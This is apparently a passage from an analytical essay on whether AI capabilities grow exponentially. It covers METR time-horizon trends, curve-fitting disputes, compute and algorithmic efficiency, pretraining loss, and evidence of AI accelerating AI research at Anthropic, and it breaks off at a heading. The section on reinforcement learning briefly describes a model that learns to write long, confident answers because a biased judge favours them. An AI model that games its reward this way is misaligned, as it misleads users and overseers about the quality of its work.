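| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figures for Opus 4.6. The interval around its estimated time horizon runs from a little under half the estimate to more than five times the estimate. Many successes on shorter tasks show that the horizon is at least several hours, but only a handful of tasks are long enough to show that it is below, say, 40 hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 with an estimated horizon more than twice as long, but the two models' intervals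 overlap widely.

The human times for the longest tasks are also weakly supported, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the other 26. METR concluded in its February 2026 progress report that it needed much longer tasks. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the current tasks. The model's result therefore shows only that its horizon is at least 16 hours.

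METR added the longer tasks in its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report, says that some abilities were still improving exponentially. METR had also added more open-ended tasks, and models remained weaker on those that required judgment.

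*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing the news site The Information, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Faisal and Newsroom America both give the doubling time on the original chart as four months, which is closer to METR's revised figure for growth since 2023 than to the seven months in the original paper.

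Most human times in the new collection are estimates too. Going from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to a 40-hour week takes about 9.4 doublings. If experts had estimated all the longest tasks at twice their true length, the real number would be 8.4, and the average doubling time since GPT-4 would be only 12% longer. But Opus 4.5 is just 2.9 doublings below a 40-hour week, so the same error would make the doubling time since Opus 4.5 about 50% longer. The recent pace, which makes forecasts so dramatic, is therefore much less certain than the long-run trend.

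Forecasters have erred in both directions. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which could have meant a horizon of eight hours by August, but the best result that month was GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes. In January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year and a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By March she thought this forecast was much too conservative, and in November the reported horizon was already about 40 hours, though on different tasks.

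Kwa and colleagues' prediction about month-long software tasks now looks cautious, at least for tasks like METR's. A working month is about two doublings longer than a working week. Two doublings would take a little over seven months at the latest pace and about 14 months at the original one. At either pace, AI would reach month-long tasks well before their deadline of March 2030.

### Has the curve already begun to bend?

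In February 2026, Ge and colleagues argued that the data supported levelling off about as well as exponential growth. They used METR's results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted the curve

h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and timing. The best fit put the inflection point on 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues had also considered a logistic curve, but said its inflection point would be far in the future.

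Ge and colleagues chose the curve that minimised the average squared error in minutes. Their logistic curve scores 27 on this measure and METR's exponential scores 340, which correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. But errors on the newest models dominate the average. If a curve put GPT-4's horizon at twice METR's original estimate of 5.4 minutes, the squared error would be 29. The same twofold error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes, would give a squared error of about 30,000. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so the line was bound to do worse on a measure it wasn't fitted to minimise.

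However, the simple curve predicts a definite ceiling of about 200 minutes, or 3 hours 20 minutes. METR's original estimates were 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released that July. The curve therefore passes through roughly 100 minutes at its inflection point in early June, where it reaches half its ceiling.

Later models exceeded the ceiling in the preprint by Ge and colleagues. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 4.8 hours on the original tasks, but this was weak evidence against the curve because the confidence interval ran from about 1.8 to 21 hours. Opus 4.6 is a better test, though METR measured it on the revised tasks, which gave GPT-5 a 55% longer horizon. Raising the ceiling by the same 55% gives about 5.2 hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, and the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, is still just above the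 adjusted ceiling. METR first published a result for this model eleven days after the preprint's date. Mythos Preview later reached a horizon of at least 16 hours, about three times the adjusted ceiling.

This outcome is consistent with METR's reasons for rejecting a logistic curve. METR had seen no sign of slowing, and it noted that small changes in data from only the left side of a logistic curve can produce very different estimates of its ceiling.

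Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which is harder to test. They split a model's capability into what it can do without extended reasoning and what reasoning adds:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Here b is the base capability and r is the reasoning capability, which counts only for models trained to reason. Each follows its own S-curve. The two are multiplied because reasoning helps a strong base model much more than a weak one. On this account, base models improved rapidly at first, then began to level off as making them larger became too expensive, but the total kept rising because reasoning arrived in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview.

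This model's fitted S-curves had inflection points in November 2024 for base capability and June 2026 for reasoning. Its forecast therefore nearly matched METR's exponential until July 2026 and levelled off afterwards. Its squared error was 204, compared with 2,875 for a version that used exponentials instead of S-curves. It also fit the data better than METR's line, but it has more adjustable parameters.

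By mid-2026 the horizon had exceeded the forecasts of both METR's original trend and the two-part model. On METR's trend, doubling every 196 days from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes, the horizon would reach about 6.4 hours in early July 2026, or about 10 hours with the 55% adjustment for the new tasks. Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours in May. The two-part model agreed with METR's trend up to that point, so it was too slow as well.

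Ge and colleagues' proof for products of S-curves has the same difficulty. All k components have equally steep curves, so the product grows like eᵏˣ at first, and its growth rate drops by the same amount each time a component levels off. Suppose three components would each double every 21 months. Their product doubles every 7 months at first, then every 10.5, then every 21, and then hardly grows at all. The doubling time can only get longer, whereas METR's record shows it getting shorter.

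The two-part model avoids this because its reasoning curve can be steeper than its base curve, so growth can speed up when reasoning arrives. But a model that gains a new component after each surprise can fit any past record. Ge and colleagues accept that the important question is whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will come. Their general warning is sound, since the evidence from 2026 counts against a slowdown in mid-2025 but not against one in 2027.

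*METR Time Horizons* gives a different reason to expect a slowdown. It attributes the faster pace to a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, in which models train by attempting tasks and receiving rewards for success. Developers can't keep expanding this training so quickly once it takes up a sizable share of their spending on computing, so the article predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November shows little sign of a slowdown yet.

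### How well do human times measure difficulty?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian found the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes by replacing log t with a flexible curve, f(log t), that could bend to fit the results. They used the same curve for all 26 models, so it converts human time into difficulty for AI systems in general. Outside the flat stretch, the curve stayed close to METR's straight line.

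To check that the bend was real, they divided METR's 79 families of related tasks into five groups. They fitted the curves on four groups and predicted the results on the fifth, then repeated this until each group had served as the test. Their two versions predicted success better than METR's approach on all 12 measures they used. The improvement came mainly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era. Some new estimates for these models lie outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the methods give nearly the same curves.

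METR's chart therefore exaggerates progress during the GPT-4 era, but this doesn't overturn the trend. METR fits the success curves without using release dates, so the straight line on the chart is an observation rather than a product of the formula. Nguyen and Fithian explicitly say they don't challenge the exponential growth.

They also compared METR's time horizons with the ability scores their method gives each model, which are based on its results across all the tasks and aren't converted into minutes. When they stretched and shifted these scores to match the scale of METR's chart, the two series were almost identical (R² = 0.996). The scores matched METR's horizons more closely than the researchers' own improved horizons did. They suggest that METR may have been measuring this underlying ability without intending to.

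If so, the same record could show roughly linear growth in ability on METR's software tasks, and exponential growth in the time horizon only after we convert that ability into hours. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, would say that even the linear description goes too far, because no measure of AI capability has a unit that always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. This is a good reason not to conclude from METR's chart that intelligence is growing exponentially. The objection doesn't apply to the narrower claim that the human working time of the software tasks a model can complete has grown exponentially, because that claim is only about hours.

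The curve could bend again on longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian studied tasks that take people up to about 30 hours, and they see no reason why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate beyond that. If tasks of 40 and 200 hours are about equally hard for AI, a small improvement could take a model from one to the other within months. If difficulty rises steeply instead, the length of task that AI can complete could stall while models continue to improve.

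METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known, although it may come from a few successful attempts or from an estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to include this uncertainty in the final results and to account for people who tried a task and failed.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves changed far more:

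- Including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%.
- Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. METR's averages leave out people who didn't finish, so they make hard tasks look shorter than they are.
- An error as large as the typical difference between one person and another could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The doubling time barely changes because multiplying every horizon by the same number shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope. An error of a factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so at the pace since 2023 it would change the date at which models reach a given horizon by about five months.

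Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger professionals may have tackled the harder tasks, a possibility METR's public data can't rule out. If so, their times would be too short compared with those for easy tasks, the newest models' true horizons would be longer than METR's estimates, and real growth would be faster than the chart shows. If the longest tasks were instead overestimated, real growth would be slower than the chart shows.

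Individual horizon figures also varied when METR changed the software it uses to run the tests. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes with the old software and 164 with the new, while o3's was 94 and 78. These differences are well within the confidence intervals, so stating a model's horizon as "2 hours 17 minutes" implies far more precision than the measurement has.

### Time horizons outside software

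An exponential trend in software tasks might not extend to other kinds of work. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a July 2025 study by METR's Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng, reports similar exponential trends in other domains but very different horizons. METR expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a model that can do a day's programming might manage only minutes of some other job.

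If two kinds of work improve at the same rate, the one with the shorter horizon follows the other after a delay. In that case, the gains are uneven but not confined to software. A hundredfold gap is 6.6 doublings, which means a delay of almost four years at one doubling every seven months, or two years at one every 3.6 months. If software improves faster, however, the other areas fall further behind every year.

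The time horizon may not be a sensible measure for some kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian report that Kwa and Cheng found only a weak relationship between how long questions about videos take humans and how well AI answers them. A short clip can contain a detail that models miss, while a question about an hour-long film can be easy. Mertens and colleagues later found a similarly weak relationship across a broad range of jobs, using thousands of workers' evaluations.

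When human time hardly predicts success, β in METR's formula is small, and a small improvement in a model produces a large increase in its horizon. With β = 1, an improvement that doubles a model's odds of success on every task also doubles its horizon. With β = 0.2, the same improvement multiplies the horizon by 32, because the formula divides the gain by β before converting it into time. A small measurement error could be magnified in the same way. Human time predicts success well across METR's software tasks as a whole, so this problem doesn't affect the trend there.

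METR warns that, even within computing, an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can replace an employee for a day. An employee knows the project, deals with other people and often works towards goals that no program can score. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that horizons on real research work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than those extrapolated from METR's chart.

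## Is performance growing exponentially, or only the resources behind it?

Developers have used far more computing power for each new generation of models, so longer time horizons and higher scores have cost more and more to achieve. Some sceptics accept that resources have grown exponentially but argue that results have grown much more slowly. If each improvement costs many times more than the last, continued progress requires budgets to keep multiplying, which they can't do indefinitely.

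### How fast compute has grown

The best-known early figures come from *AI and Compute*, which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published for OpenAI in 2018. They estimated that the compute used to train the largest AI systems since AlexNet had grown more than 300,000-fold in under six years, doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about 11.5-fold a year.

That pace did not last. According to Our World in Data, the training compute of notable models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010, doubling every 5.7 months. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), gives a growth rate of about fourfold a year over the past decade for the largest training runs. Over eight years, the 2018 pace would have multiplied compute by 300 million, while growth of 4.3-fold a year multiplies it by about 120,000.

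OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimated training compute so far, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. But about half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that outsiders usually guess too high. He writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations.

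More of the growth in computing power has come from spending than from better chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power a dollar buys has risen about 1.5-fold a year, and investment in hardware about 2.5-fold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year.

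The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the largest runs will have to last longer or use a rising share of the world's AI chips, and neither can continue indefinitely.

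### What exponential compute does to an error rate

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its training compute, data or size. The simplest kind is a power law,

error = k · C^(−a)

Here C is training compute, and k and a are constants that researchers estimate from results. Suppose compute starts at C₀ and grows by a factor g every year, so that C = C₀ · gᵗ after t years. Then

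error = k · C₀^(−a) · (g^(−a))ᵗ

The error is multiplied by the same factor, g^(−a), every year, so exponential growth in compute produces exponential decay in error. The error's halving time is the doubling time of compute divided by a.

When a is small, this decay is slow, because halving the error takes 2^(1/a) times as much compute. If a = 0.1, each halving multiplies the compute required by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The table shows how quickly the error would fall with a = 0.1 and various rates of growth in compute.

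| Growth in compute per year | Fall in error per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 9% | 7.6 years |
| 4.3-fold | 14% | 4.8 years |
| 11.5-fold | 22% | 2.8 years |

Optimists and sceptics can both find support in this formula. At the current pace, the number of answers per mistake doubles every 4.8 years, but each doubling takes a thousand times more compute.

The formula also implies that the error would stop falling if developers stopped increasing compute, unless they found better methods.

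Real exponents can be smaller than 0.1. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.05 for language models' loss, which measures how badly they predict text. With that exponent, ten times more compute lowers the loss by 11%. But text is never fully predictable, so the loss has a floor above zero, and a power law can describe only the part above it. Genewein and colleagues note that scaling laws have predicted results very well over limited ranges, though simple versions sometimes break down.

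### Thompson's warning about rising costs

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Neil Thompson and colleagues made the most prominent case that AI could not keep improving by using ever more computing power. They found that progress in image classification, object detection, question answering, translation and the recognition of names in text had all relied heavily on increases in computing power. They concluded that continuing this way was becoming economically, technically and environmentally unsustainable, and that the field would need much more efficient methods.

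*Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*, a 2021 article in IEEE Spectrum, estimated that halving the error took more than 500 times as much compute. That corresponds to an exponent of about 1/9, close to the 0.1 in the example. It also estimated that training a system with a 5% error rate on ImageNet would cost about $100 billion.

The warning was right that developers would need enormously more compute, but it was a poor guide to the next few years. Developers bought the compute. Anthropic alone is now spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year, though this covers far more than a single training run. Researchers also kept finding ways to get the same result with less compute, as Thompson and colleagues had said they must, whereas the $100 billion estimate assumed no such gains.

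### The same result for less compute

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown tracked how much compute newer methods needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. By 2019 it took 44 times less compute than in 2012, a reduction of about 1.7-fold a year, with no contribution from cheaper chips.

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given result in image classification every nine months, with a wide 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. For modern models, Ho and colleagues' 2025 study behind the Epoch Capabilities Index estimated that the compute needed for a given result falls about sixfold a year.

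The table shows how long a 1,024-fold saving would take at each rate. If a = 0.1, that saving would be enough to halve the error without more hardware.

| Estimate | Saving per year | Time to save 1,024-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7-fold | 12.8 years |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2.5-fold | 7.5 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 3.9 years |

These estimates cover different tasks and periods, so the table doesn't show that algorithmic progress has sped up. Hernandez and Brown's figure also measures the compute needed to match a result that was already years old, and a method that reduces that compute may help the best models less.

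Still, the estimates undermine Brooks's argument that nothing like Moore's Law lay behind AI. Genewein and colleagues describe roughly exponential improvement in efficiency over a decade. They attribute it largely to many small changes, and less to breakthroughs such as the transformer (the network design behind today's language models).

Researchers often multiply hardware and algorithmic gains and call the result effective compute. If better chips multiply effective compute by 1.5 a year, higher spending by 2.5 and better algorithms by 3, it grows 11.25-fold a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to tenfold. In the power-law example, tenfold annual growth would halve the error every three years.

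For someone who wants a fixed result, AI is improving exponentially in cost, a measure that clearly matters. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, even if investment stops growing. If that continued, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen even faster since 2023, by an average of 13-fold a year in one estimate they cite. Someone who wants the best possible result doesn't see these savings, because developers put them into stronger models.

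### What does a straight line on the capabilities index mean?

In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

As with chess ratings, a fixed gain in points on this index multiplies the odds of success on each benchmark by a fixed factor, so a straight line isn't evidence that progress is slow. Suppose 14 points multiply the odds by five on a benchmark where the best model scores 10%. At 14 points a year, the best scores over the next three years would be 36%, 74% and 93%. That progress is linear on the index, exponential in the odds and S-shaped in the score.

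If effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, each 14-point gain on the index has taken about ten times as much effective compute as the one before. By this measure, returns to compute are diminishing. But a linear improvement on the index can still be very large in practice, because METR's time horizons grow roughly exponentially with the index.

Small differences on the index deserve little weight. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee gives the model a score of 166, but by November Epoch AI put it at 169. At 14 points a year, that difference equals about eleven weeks of progress. Lee also reports separate scores of 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, so a single score doesn't show how the model's performance varies between fields.

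The line may also have bent upwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to earlier results on four measures of capability. It then tested how well each curve predicted later results, mainly those of the next six months. This is a stronger test than checking how closely a curve follows the data it was fitted to.

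Growth had sped up since 2023 in three of the measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and a combined score on mathematics tests. Two straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the researchers could not pin down an exact rate. The remaining measure came from WeirdML, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no speed-up, but it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to rule one out.

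Two straight lines, the second steeper than the first, suggest that one new method raised the rate of progress, which then held steady. That supports a different forecast from a smooth curve that keeps steepening. Epoch AI found the two-line pattern in April, before the results that led METR to look for a newer speed-up.

### Pretraining loss as a measure of progress

Developers can tune models to benchmarks, so it helps to have a measure that doesn't depend on test questions. Two companies published one in late 2026. Language models first learn to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then go through further training that includes reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, after the first stage only. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each correct token in a text of N tokens, then

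loss = −(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2.5 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 2.5 equally likely tokens.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own computer code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

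With natural logarithms, a fall in loss of 0.022 raises the typical probability of the correct token by about 2%, and a fall of 0.156 raises it by about 17%. Nobody knows how much of the remaining loss a perfect model could remove. If the lowest achievable loss were 0.70, a fall from 0.90 to 0.88 would remove a tenth of the avoidable loss but only about 2% of the total.

The speed-up is surprising under a simple scaling law, by which steady growth in effective compute should reduce loss by a little less each year as it approaches the floor. A much faster fall means that effective compute began to grow faster, the law changed, or the measurement was flawed. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement problem. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out text. Between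 GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, which could distort comparisons across that change.

Loss also fails to capture much of the improvement in capability. It barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, yet benchmark scores rose enormously. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, that 22-point gap is more than a year and a half of progress.

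Jared Kaplan replied to OpenAI on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve and similar examples. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, lists three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly equal losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the index. GPT-4.5 scored lower than o3 (137 against 149) even though its loss was also lower (about 0.876 against 0.902).

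This limits a 2024 finding by Du and colleagues that models of different sizes performed about equally well on other tasks if they had the same pretraining loss. Their models had not gone through the reinforcement learning that now separates o3 from GPT-4o. Kaplan still calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Pachocki proposed that companies use loss, among other measures, to set common limits on their models. A company under such a limit would have a reason to make its model's loss look worse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never uses the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it would have infinite perplexity on text containing a Z because it gives that letter zero probability.

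The loss figures are mixed evidence on whether progress is exponential. From 2023 to late 2025, OpenAI's models improved mostly through training after pretraining, so their benchmark gains did not come simply from better prediction. In 2026 prediction itself improved quickly, which is hard to explain as tuning to popular benchmarks. But this evidence comes from one company and a small sample of its own code.

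### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Kurzweil argued for exponential growth on the grounds that better tools help build still better ones. AI would have this feedback loop if models did enough of the research to make the next models arrive sooner. METR looked for this loop at Anthropic between August and October 2026, in the most detailed outside study so far.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Its team, equal to two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks on the study. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing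 and the use of AI.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for this drop, that Anthropic's older scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

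Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the released models alone could fit a single jump with no lasting change of pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Outsiders can't check the unreleased models for themselves.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current speed-up and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. But EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's share and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. Other factors had probably contributed to the gains of late 2025, and AI systems had not yet carried out major model-training tasks on their own.

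METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can therefore check the reasoning behind the 1.9 figure but have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

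If the doubling is real, AI must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence. Her argument starts from effective compute. If hardware normally grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows 24-fold. Doubling the pace means achieving two years' growth in one, or 576-fold. If hardware still grows only fourfold, algorithmic efficiency must grow 144-fold instead of sixfold. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 2.8 times the usual pace, within Cotra's range of 2 to 3.

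Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so faster work alone speeds up progress by a smaller factor. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so progress rises with the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to perhaps tenfold because researchers find the easiest improvements first. Anthropic staff gave estimates as high as 12-fold in informal polls, which agrees with her calculation, but METR gave these polls little weight because respondents had not thought long about their answers.

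### How strong is the feedback loop?

Ramez Naam also bases his case against runaway progress on diminishing returns. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology. But he argues that progress gets harder over time, so keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and developers may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

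A simple model shows what is at stake. Suppose every gain in AI's ability leads, through faster research, to a further gain f times as large. An initial gain of 1 then grows to

1 + f + f² + f³ + … = 1 / (1 − f)

as long as f is below 1. If f is 1 or more, the sum has no limit and the loop can continue without outside help. If Naam's estimate means that f is between 0.1 and 0.2, AI adds only 11 to 25% to the progress that people and hardware would produce anyway.

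METR's central estimate implies a stronger loop. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. AI has then multiplied that pace by 2/1.2, or 1.67, so f is 0.4. If the true speed-up is 1.3 and AI's share of the increase is the same, f is about 0.18, within Naam's range. If the speed-up is 3, f is about 0.53. All these values are below 1, so METR's result is compatible with faster progress that still depends on growing supplies of chips, money and people.

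The model treats f as fixed, but whether it stays fixed is the main point in dispute. It should rise as AI takes over more of the research and fall as the easy improvements run out. Genewein and colleagues think the loop could in principle produce growth faster than exponential, but expect that frictions would eventually bend the curve into an S-shape, at a point nobody can yet locate.

Naam published his essay in September 2026, five weeks before METR's assessment. He wrote in a heading that there are no signs of acceleration, a claim that is hard to maintain given the later evidence, at least for well-specified tasks at Anthropic. That evidence is less damaging to his argument that the loop is too weak to sustain itself. Naam wrote that he could be wrong, as earlier forecasters who underestimated AI had been, and called for better data. In METR's assessment, Anthropic redacted much of the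 data that could settle how strong the loop is.

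## Are today's gains confined to tasks that can be checked automatically?

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before covers only well-specified tasks. Most of the evidence for rapid progress has the same limit, because capability indices and time horizons rest mainly on tasks with a definite right answer. Critics now say that AI is improving quickly at code and mathematics, where a program can check the result, and far more slowly at everything else. Their claim is much like the one about images and speech in 2017. Epoch AI also warned that the speed-up it had measured since 2024 may not extend to tasks whose results are harder to check.

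Researchers call a task verifiable if someone can check its result quickly and accurately, often with a program. For example, a programmer can quickly test whether a sorting program works, but a company that decides to enter the Brazilian market won't know whether it was right for several years, if ever.

### How a model learns from a checker

The critics base their claim on reinforcement learning, which developers have expanded rapidly since 2024. Suppose a model tries a programming problem eight times and two of its programs pass the tests. Each pass gets a reward of 1 and each failure gets 0, so the average reward is 0.25. In a common version of the method, training then makes the steps in the two successful attempts more likely, with a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the steps in the six failed attempts less likely, with a weight of 0.25.

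Nobody has to write out a correct solution, so a model can learn to solve problems that its trainers could not. But if all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need a large supply of problems near the limit of the model's ability, and a quick way to mark an enormous number of attempts. Code and mathematics offer both. A computer can run a program's tests in seconds, and a proof checker such as Lean can confirm every step of a formal proof. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example of the opposite kind of task, because success is hard to define and slow to confirm.

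An unreliable judge weakens this training but doesn't stop it. If a judge marks a quarter of all attempts wrongly, at random, a good attempt scores 0.75 on average and a bad one 0.25. The difference is half what a perfect checker would give, so the model needs roughly four times as many attempts to get an equally clear signal. Systematic errors do more damage, because a model whose judge favours long, confident answers will learn to write them.

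### Mathematics in 2026

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems with known answers. In August 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd joined a forecasting panel and predicted that the best score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel's forecasts. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score was already 40% by the end of 2025 and had reached 94% by September 2026.

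In September 2026, AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, though formal validation could take several years. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for a result of this kind was about 2054. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving problems with known answers and finding new results. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted such progress, and Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

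The broadest count is in the LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), which ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. During a wave of AI results, mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four. The pace can't last on this list, since at that rate the other 68 would all be resolved in about 13 months.

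djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. One might expect AI's share to be much higher, since a computer can try huge numbers of cases and a single counterexample refutes a conjecture.

These results fit the critics' explanation, because mathematicians can check a proof far more easily than they can find one. But critics tend to leave out the judgment needed to find a proof. A model has to decide which approach looks promising and when to abandon it, and a proof checker evaluates only the finished proof, not those choices. Reinforcement learning can evidently teach this judgment as long as the final result can be checked. It is not yet known whether the judgment carries over to work with no checkable result.

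### Where judgment still lets models down

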